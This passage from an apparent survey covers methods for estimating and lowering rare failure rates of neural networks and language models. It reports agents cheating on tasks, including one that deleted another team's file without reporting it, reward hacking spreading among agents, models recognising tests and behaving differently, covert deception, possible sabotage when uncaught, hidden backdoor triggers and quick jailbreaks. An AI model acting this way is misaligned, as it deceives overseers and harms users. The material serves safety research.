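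Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of responses and any way of grouping them. Under further assumptions, it converges to the true value as the number of responses grows. The grouping affects only the variance, but it can change it greatly. In a test with a model that writes children's stories, 13 of about a million direct samples were toxic, a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run of the new method used 14,336 samples. Grouping texts by a toxicity score gave a less precise estimate than direct sampling with the same number of samples. Grouping them first by the model's internal activations and later by the score was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

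Even that version gave 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard deviation of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, so a single run provides little more than the order of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ in the same test, larger than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling. Its large savings evidently don't extend to every model and prompt.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the new method came closer to the reference rates than importance sampling did in all three categories reported. The reference rates in two of these categories were 2.6% and 3.8%, so direct sampling with the same 1,024 samples would have found about 27 and 39 failures and also worked well.

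The benefit is clearer when developers change their definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in another story test, the true failure rate rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The best versions of their method reused the old samples and estimated the new rate to within about 2%. Two proposal-based methods, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had focused on the old definition.

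### Measuring a failure where it is common

Fine-tuning can make a failure so rare that developers can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped. If neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one fails in 2,000 samples, the rule of three gives both the same upper bound on their failure rate, 0.15%. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure the failure rate in altered models where the failure is common, then extrapolate to the unaltered models.

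The altered models form a series with a setting α. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the original at α = 0, while higher values increasingly reverse the effect of fine-tuning. An unlabelled scan measures how far each version's responses have moved from those of the original. From this, the program chooses a value α* where failures should be frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate should still rise in a roughly straight line. It then labels one batch of responses at α* and estimates the rate at any other setting β as

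P̂(β) = P̂(α*)·exp[s·(β − α*)].

The slope s also comes from that batch. It is the rate at which a failing response's log probability changes with α, averaged over the failing responses.

In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α* = 4.5, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.3, and a bend in the line could change it by more.

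Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. They compared its estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of samples. With about 1,000 labelled responses per batch, 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. On short expressions, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than ALE but needed about four times as many labels.

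Longer functions can fail in several ways, and importance sampling sometimes used a poor proposal distribution for them. In one task with a true failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, none of the target model's failing programs appeared among the failures sampled from the altered model. Importance sampling gave an estimate about 60 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. ALE also made large errors, including one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. The method requires the token probabilities of both models, and the tests covered only one model family, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

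### Forecasting the worst prompts

Even accurate values of r(c) for a thousand test prompts don't show what the worst of a million prompts will do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test set. Let R(n) be the value of r(c) that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions

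−ln R(n) ≈ A·n⁻ᵏ

when n is large. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line, which the method fits to the ten highest values in the test set.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step also shrinks it by a third, the threshold is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for one prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000, and 6.5% for one in a million. A developer could thus expect about one prompt in a million to fail at least once in every 15 attempts or so, without having seen any failures in testing.

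Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead of all harmful answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, that share rose to 86%.

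The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key piece of information as a failure, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether some prompt would fail more than half the time.

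With only ten points, the fitted line depends heavily on which prompts are in the test set, and a rare group of dangerous prompts may be missing from it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude.

### Estimates are not upper bounds

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
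| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton; Angell and colleagues) | The proposal can produce every failure | Unbiased |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | None for unbiasedness | Unbiased |
| QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Two parts of the activations are independent | None |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | The fitted distribution matches the real activations | None for the real model |
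| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | None |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | The largest risks keep growing at the fitted rate | None |
| Failure-free direct tests | Independent samples from the operating distribution | Upper bound at a stated confidence |

An unbiased estimate of the failure probability p equals p on average. If the estimate is also never negative, it exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time, by Markov's inequality. Developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at least a twentieth of their estimate. An upper bound would be more useful, but unbiasedness alone doesn't provide one, because an unbiased method may return zero in almost every run and a huge value in the rest.

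If the weights have a known maximum, they also give an upper bound, but it is usually loose. In the example with two types of failing prompt, no weight exceeds 9. With 1,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality would add 9 × √(ln 20/2,000), or about 0.35, to the estimate. A bound of 35% is useless when the true probability is 10⁻⁵. A thousand direct samples without a failure would give a bound of 0.3%.

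### Errors in the failure labels

All these methods, including direct testing, count what the judge labels as failures. If the judge catches a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses, the rate of flagged responses is

s·p + f·(1 − p).

With p = 10⁻⁶, s = 0.9 and f = 10⁻⁴, this is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true failure rate. Taking more samples would only estimate this inflated rate more precisely. False alarms can also distort results from repeated sampling. If a model never failed, a judge with f = 10⁻⁴ would still flag at least one of 10,000 responses for 63% of prompts. Some of the high shares that Angell and colleagues found after 10,000 samples may therefore reflect judge errors.

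People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged responses, which are few. Missed failures are much harder to correct because they are hidden among the responses that passed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten million passed responses is harmful, people would have to read 30 million of them and find none that are harmful.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful responses that escape detection. Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoided the problem by choosing failures that a parser or an executable test can detect.

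## Making rare failures in language models rarer

Once developers have estimated how often a language model fails, they can try to lower the rate by changing its training data or its parameters. Neither change makes failure impossible, because the model's last operation, the softmax, gives every possible token a probability above zero. Any text can therefore appear unless developers block the least probable tokens. So far, developers have relied mostly on testing to estimate how small the chance of a harmful text has become.

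### Removing dangerous text before training

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers can filter this collection to remove text about a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out knowledge relevant to biological weapons and pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering kept much of the dangerous knowledge out of the models without measurably harming unrelated abilities.

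The effect of filtering was unusually durable. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it on the missing material, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such training on 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after pretraining had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. Filtering also seems poorly suited to preventing failures such as flattery or cheating, which require no specialist knowledge that could be filtered out.

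### Training on feedback

Fine-tuning on feedback, as in RLHF, changes a model's parameters after pretraining and can have a large effect. Safe RLHF, for example, reduced harmful responses from 53% to 2.45%.

Further training can quickly undo such gains. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models were fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, and their rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, so the effect may be smaller on other tasks.

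### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a model also trains on prompts that people or programs have designed to cause failures. In 2022, the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research tested how reliable this could make a system (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). One language model continued stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject every continuation in which someone was injured. With a strict threshold, the classifier cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, or one in 33,000, which was close to the lowest rate the team could measure.

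The classifier achieved that rate before any adversarial training. The team then paid contractors to write examples that the classifier wrongly accepted, and trained it on them. After this training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a software tool that helped them search. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not improve. Redwood had hoped for a classifier with no failures that anyone could find, but contractors still found them, and random samples still contained a few.

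More recent defences have also been vulnerable to new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, including some that rely on training against attacks. Most of the original studies had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

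### Unlearning

Unlearning aims for the effect of filtering the training data without repeating pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced one method, RMU, which adjusts the parameters so that text about a dangerous subject produces scrambled activations in a middle layer, while activations for other text stay roughly the same. RMU reduced a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only one point.

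The change was much less durable than filtering. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the lost ability by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to biology. Those examples could not have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters.

### How much current models differ

Developers combine several of these methods, and the resulting models fail at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table shows the average share of runs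 in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, so developers' choices evidently matter a lot. But none of these rates is an upper bound on how often a model will cheat in use. One reason is that there were only 25 scenarios, so a rate of 4% could come entirely from one of them. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to 11% of all such scenarios, at 95% confidence. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

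The failure rate also depends on the test conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, placed agents in networks of 256, where they could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A test of agents working alone would not detect this effect.

Finally, the test may overlook some cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls its cheating rates lower-bound estimates because the model that checks the agents' work may miss cases.

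### Lowering an estimate instead of finding failures

Feedback and adversarial training both need examples of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to train without them. Developers would again estimate Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where the test C is now a catastrophe detector that returns 1 if an output of the model M would cause large-scale harm. They would calculate the estimate from the parameters of M and C, then adjust M's parameters until the estimate is acceptably low.

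If C is also a neural network, M and C together form one larger network. The simplest version of the proposal starts with a description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed. Suppose 100 neurons receive independent standard Gaussian inputs. After a ReLU, each neuron's output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the next layer adds up these outputs and divides by 10, the result has a mean of 3.99 and a standard deviation of 0.58. If a result above 7 counts as a catastrophe, treating the result as Gaussian gives a catastrophe probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, without running the network on any inputs.

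The true probability is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, fourteen times higher than the estimate, because ReLU outputs are skewed towards large values. A standard correction for skew raises the estimate only to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is therefore not a sound bound like those in certified training, and it can be too high or too low.

The next table compares the proposal with adversarial training. In both, a red team, whose job is to provoke failures, looks for weaknesses.

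| | Adversarial training | Training on an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What the red team looks for | An input on which the model fails | A distribution that may contain such an input |
| How developers detect the problem | They run the model on the input | They calculate a probability from the parameters |
| What training changes | The response to that input | The estimated probability over the whole distribution |
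| When training stops | The red team finds no more failing inputs | The red team finds no distribution with a high estimate |
| What can still go wrong | Failures on inputs that nobody tried | Failures outside the chosen distributions, or a wrong estimate |

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a red team would have to write convincing newspaper articles from 2032, and a capable model might notice a mistake, such as the wrong president. With a good estimator of the probability of failure, the team could instead fill in the names and other details at random.

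Suppose the model accepts the date only if three details look right, and each independently looks right in one article in a thousand. All three then look right in one article in a billion, so testing the model on a million articles would almost certainly not trigger the harmful behavior. But an estimator might find the three neurons that respond to these details and detect that the model acts harmfully when all three are active. It could then multiply the neurons' probabilities of being active to get 10⁻⁹, and training could lower that number by changing the connections involved.

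The Alignment Research Center is particularly concerned with models that behave well in tests so they can cause harm later. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its estimated probability of catastrophe would therefore be higher than a harmless model's, even if testers never caught it.

### Wide random networks

In May 2026, researchers at the Center showed that this kind of calculation can beat sampling in a simple case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron receives the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer. All layers have the same width n, and the weights are random Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n. For one particular set of weights θ, the task is to estimate

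E[f(x)], for x drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution,

which is the network's average output over random inputs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation with 100 neurons. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian, such as skew. The method has four steps:

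1. Write down the cumulants of the input. For a standard Gaussian, the means are 0, the variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each layer of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step adds no new error, because the sums are linear.
3. At each activation function, such as a ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials and use the series to approximate the new cumulants, up to a chosen order K.
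4. At the output, return the means.

For wide networks, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. This requires adjusting for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, because those terms do not shrink as the network gets wider. When the researchers left out these adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of about n. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error. It also averages the error over random networks, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

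In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of them, so the savings in running time are smaller.

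The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output became the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs for the same precision. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested until probabilities fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

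They also used such estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training reduced a calculated estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs, without using sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. The experiment did not involve a rare failure, so it doesn't show whether training on an estimate can make one rarer.

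The lower efficiency may be because the guarantees apply only to random weights, and the small network's weights stopped being random as it learned. This is a far bigger problem for language models, because their useful and harmful behaviour both come from patterns that training puts in the weights. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work.

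### What the method still lacks

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, describes how the method might work on a powerful model. Developers would watch training and record each new structure as it forms in the weights. They would convert these records into advice for an estimator of the probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower the estimate.

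Watching the training may be necessary because a finished network's weights may not show how it works. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, we could learn nothing from analysing them that we couldn't learn by running the network.

Most of the pipeline does not exist yet. The Alignment Research Center has estimators for some simple systems, but it has no general way to recognise structure, record it or use it. According to the account, researchers do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of this problem.

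Real inputs are another problem, because no formula describes the prompts that people send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center would let developers learn about prompts from samples, because the outside world has not been optimised to fool developers, though a model may have been. The center has spent little time on this problem or on defining which outcomes a model should aim for.

### A trigger that nobody can test

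Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, has described a failure that this method could miss. Suppose a model behaves well until a prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers cannot supply the right ones. A random guess at one factor would be right about once in 10³⁰⁵ tries, so even a perfect estimator would give a negligible probability of failure on random guesses, and training to lower that probability would barely change the model. If someone later published the factors, every copy of the model could soon encounter them.

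Hilton's partial answer is that a red team may be able to define a distribution of inputs that it can't sample from. The team could specify "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" and use the estimator to estimate how likely the model is to fail on them. But the team would have to suspect this particular trigger, and there are far too many possible triggers to list. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this problem and hopes to include in the estimate any information the model has about its future inputs, but it has no working method for doing so.

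### Relying on a catastrophe detector

The method also depends on the detector, C. The Alignment Research Center would start with a weaker, trusted model as C, give it extra time, and let it question M and run experiments. The Center argues that C could miss most catastrophes and still expose a deceptive model, because a harmless model would almost never try to cause one.

This argument fails if M can identify harmful actions that the detector can never recognise. False alarms can also obscure the difference between the two kinds of model, just as they can obscure rare failures in direct tests.

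As with learned cost models, training against the estimate may favour kinds of harm that C misses. The proposed remedy, mechanistic anomaly detection, would distinguish outputs that look harmless because they are harmless from harmful outputs that M has made look harmless. According to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account, nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly paused.

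### Doubts about trained models

Estimating a probability one layer at a time can give badly wrong answers when layers depend on each other. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer recomputes it and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but an estimator that cannot model the function treats the answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. The Center considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this reason, and thinks a better estimator would have to model all the layers together.

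Another obstacle is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard. The Alignment Research Center replies that estimates need not be accurate for every possible network. It argues that training found the model's behaviour with a limited amount of computation, so a parallel process that follows training might find an explanation with a similar amount. This has not yet been shown. In the tests on small trained transformers, importance sampling still gave better estimates than methods based on activations.

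Critics doubt that any such method could handle the range of things a language model can do. For example, a chatbot given ten random words might write a story that ends with a threat. Countless plots could lead to that ending, and if the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds. The Center's usual answer is that an estimate only has to reflect the information in the model. Such an estimate might expose a model that plans to cause harm, but it would not show how often a model gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, because the model may contain no information about that rate.

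## From a guarantee to a failure rate in deployment

A bound on p applies to one network and one distribution of inputs, whatever method produced it. Both can change in use. For example, if an insulin network has p ≤ 10⁻⁴ for the adults in its trial, that bound may not hold once the manufacturer also sells the device to children.

### Two corrections for a change of inputs

Let P be the input distribution that the guarantee assumes, P′ the input distribution in deployment, and A the set of inputs on which the network fails. The failure probability is p = P(A) under the assumed distribution and p′ = P′(A) in deployment.

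The total variation distance d between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. A is one such set, so

p′ ≤ p + d.

With p = 10⁻⁴ and d = 0.01, the bound rises to 1.01%, about a hundred times the original.

The other correction uses a ratio, as conformal policy control does when it compares two models' responses. Suppose no input is more than w times as likely under P′ as under P. Adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs gives

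p′ = Σ P′(x) ≤ Σ w·P(x) = w·p, for x in A.

For continuous inputs, probability densities replace probabilities. With w = 10, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Both corrections also hold for a model with random outputs, if we weight each input by its probability of failure.

The two corrections suit different changes. If children supplied 1% of the readings in the trial and supply 10% in use, w is 10 and d is 0.09, so the ratio bounds the failure rate at 0.1% and the distance bounds it at 9%. The ratio's bound is exact if all the failures in the trial were among children, because their failure rate was then 1%, which makes the overall rate in use 0.1%. If the trial included no children and they supply 1% of the readings in use, w is infinite and only the distance gives a bound.

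Developers can also combine the two. For any w,

p′ ≤ w·p + (the share of inputs in use whose ratio exceeds w).

If the share of children grows tenfold and another 0.1% of readings come from a new type of sensor, the bound is 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%.

Finding d or w is harder. Developers can count children, but they can't measure the distance between two distributions of photographs or prompts from a modest sample. By the rule of three, they would need three million recorded inputs, none of an unfamiliar kind, to show that such inputs make up fewer than one in a million, and someone would have to be able to recognise an unfamiliar input. Fresh labelled tests from the new setting usually give a better bound than either correction.

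### Designing for every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust design allows for the change in advance. Developers choose a set U of distributions that they might meet and solve

minimise over θ the maximum over P′ in U of the average loss under P′.

If U contains one distribution for adults and one for children, training lowers whichever group's average loss is higher. If U contains every distribution in which no case is more than 1/α times as common as under P, the inner maximum is CVaR_α. This is because the worst P′ puts all its weight on the fraction α of cases with the highest loss, and CVaR_α is the average loss over those cases.

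Training on CVaR therefore protects against distribution shift as well as limiting severe outcomes. Policy B, the earlier example with rare large losses, has a mean cost of 0.01. If the distribution shifts so that no case becomes more than a hundred times as common, that mean can rise to 1, the policy's CVaR over the worst 1% of cases, but no higher.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) applies the same idea to checking a finished network. In this paper, U contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, which developers can estimate without assuming that the inputs are Gaussian. The specification limits the worst-case CVaR, the highest CVaR that any distribution in U can produce.

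The method looks for a quadratic function of the input that is never smaller than the amount by which the network violates its specification. To prove this for a candidate function, it describes each ReLU by quadratic inequalities that the neuron's input and output always satisfy. A semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, then searches for a combination of these inequalities that completes the proof. The tail average (CVaR) of the violation can't exceed that of the quadratic function, and a second semidefinite program can compute the function's worst-case CVaR.

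To protect against so many distributions, the method has to cover a large set of inputs. In one of Kishida's examples, a controller has two inputs, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The method has to cover a disc of inputs whose squared radius is 1/(2ε), where ε is the tail fraction. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the radius is 71. If the inputs were Gaussian, a disc of radius 2.1 would contain all but one in 10,000 of them.

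The largest network in the experiments classifies handwritten digits and has 32 hidden neurons. Kishida generated inputs from six distributions intended to have the mean and covariance of real images of the digit 6, and measured how far the score for 6 exceeded the highest other score. In the worst fifth of cases, this margin averaged 6.45 for uniform inputs, 4.28 for Gaussian ones and −0.09 for Student's t, a distribution with more extreme values. The network misclassified 5.7% of the Student's t inputs and none of the uniform or Gaussian ones, so matching the mean and covariance of the test data does not ensure the same failure rate.

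The negative margin can be consistent with the method's guarantee, because the specification limits the tail for each rival digit separately, whereas the measured margin uses the highest-scoring rival on each input. But the negative margin does mean that the certified property is weaker than correct classification in the tail. Kishida's method verifies fixed networks, and using it to design controllers remains future work.

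### Users who look for failures

Neither correction helps against a user who wants the network to fail, because that user can find one failing prompt and send it every time. P′ then puts all its probability on a prompt that was almost impossible under P, so d is close to 1, w is enormous and both bounds allow p′ = 1. Forecasts of the worst prompt in a larger deployment have the same weakness, because they rely on the assumption that users don't search for failing prompts.

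The time it takes to find a failure is a more useful measure here. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, states that testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they examined. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. The extra time will deter casual users but offers little protection against someone prepared to spend a day, especially as one person can publish the jailbreak for everyone else.

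A proof that covers every input in X still holds in deployment, because it doesn't depend on how users choose among those inputs. Users can still supply inputs outside X, which the proof doesn't cover. Developers can prevent this for a network that takes glucose readings by rejecting readings beyond stated limits, but nobody has a useful certified set of prompts for a large language model.

### Models that can tell a test from use

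A bound on the failure rate from held-out tests is valid only if the test inputs come from the operating distribution. Even a carefully written test differs a little from real use, and this matters much more if the model detects the difference and changes its behavior in response. All of the model's failures could then occur on inputs that no test contains.

Current models often notice when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

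Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them. The usual upper bound on its failure probability p is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If suspicion can change the model's behaviour, only about 400 of the runs show how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, and the bound for those conditions is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the model suspected a test in every run, the results would give no bound for those conditions.

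The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini not to deceive their users covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

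A later OpenAI study found the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models followed warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. All six followed them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models generated text about being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs and 4.6–23.5% of the real sessions.

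The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. The tests were matched to real sessions only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the models with better test scores tended to behave better in use, so a test can still rank models when its failure rates are wrong.

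For most models, nobody has published the size or even the direction of the effect of evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures don't show whether the choices became safer or less safe, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% may also be too low, since Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

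More realistic tests are harder for models to tell from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and instructions of a real coding assistant, then showed models one simulated session and one real one and asked which was simulated. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An accuracy of 62% is far too high for the correction above to be useful. A judge can reach accuracy a on this task only if the total variation distance d between simulated and real sessions is at least a − ½. At 62%, d is at least 0.12, so p + d can't give a bound below 12%. Even accuracy near 50% wouldn't prove that d is small, since a better judge might detect a difference that these models missed.

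Souly and colleagues also point out that a test can remain representative when an odd request makes the model suspicious, because the same request would make it suspicious in real use too. Fake tool responses are a bigger problem because real sessions don't contain them. The models sabotaged none of the safety research tasks in these tests, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage a task only when it is confident it won't be caught.

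A proof that a rule holds for every input in X applies whether or not the network treats an input as a test, because any distinction the network makes between tests and other inputs is a function of its input. This is a strong argument for hard constraints and verified components in a system that also contains a language model.

### When the network itself changes

A certificate also applies to one specific set of parameters. Developers often compress a network before installing it on a device, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Suppose a verifier has proved that the dose never exceeds 1.9 units, and the limit is 2. The proof still supports the limit if compression changes no dose by more than 0.1 units. But if the last layer computes a weighted sum of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and compression changes each weight by up to 0.001, the dose could change by as much as 1 unit.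 Most of these changes will probably cancel, but that isn't guaranteed, so developers have to verify the compressed network.

A statistical bound can sometimes carry over. The new network can fail only where the old one fails or where the two give different outputs, so

p_new ≤ p_old + Pr[the two networks disagree].

Measuring disagreement requires inputs from the operating distribution, but it doesn't require experts to label them. If the two networks agree on all of 10,000 such inputs, the second term is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence. This works for a classifier, but two versions of a language model will word almost every answer differently, so the bound would be useless.

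Fine-tuning can cause much larger changes than compression, and it can affect safety even when that isn't its aim. The Decoder reports that in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, further training for performance alone made deceptive actions more frequent again. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse in those models. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The company accepts that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

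A guarantee can stop applying after an update that leaves θ unchanged. For example, a blood glucose of 180 mg/dL is the same as 10 mmol/L. If new sensor software switches from mg/dL to mmol/L, the network receives 10 where it used to receive 180 and may withhold insulin from a patient who needs it. The proof about the network is still true, but it no longer applies to the patient's actual glucose level because it assumes readings in mg/dL.

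| Guarantee | Inputs shift | Users seek failures | Model recognises tests | Parameters change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint in the output layer | Holds if an allowed output exists | Holds if an allowed output exists | Holds | Holds if the layer stays last |
| Proof for every input in X | Holds inside X | Holds inside X | Holds | Needs a new proof |
| Safe radius around one input | Holds for that input | Holds inside the radius | Holds | Needs a new calculation |
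| Bound for every distribution in U | Holds inside U | Fails unless U includes their inputs | Fails if U omits real use | Needs a new check |
| Bound on p from held-out tests | Needs a correction | Fails | Fails | Needs new tests or a bound on disagreement |

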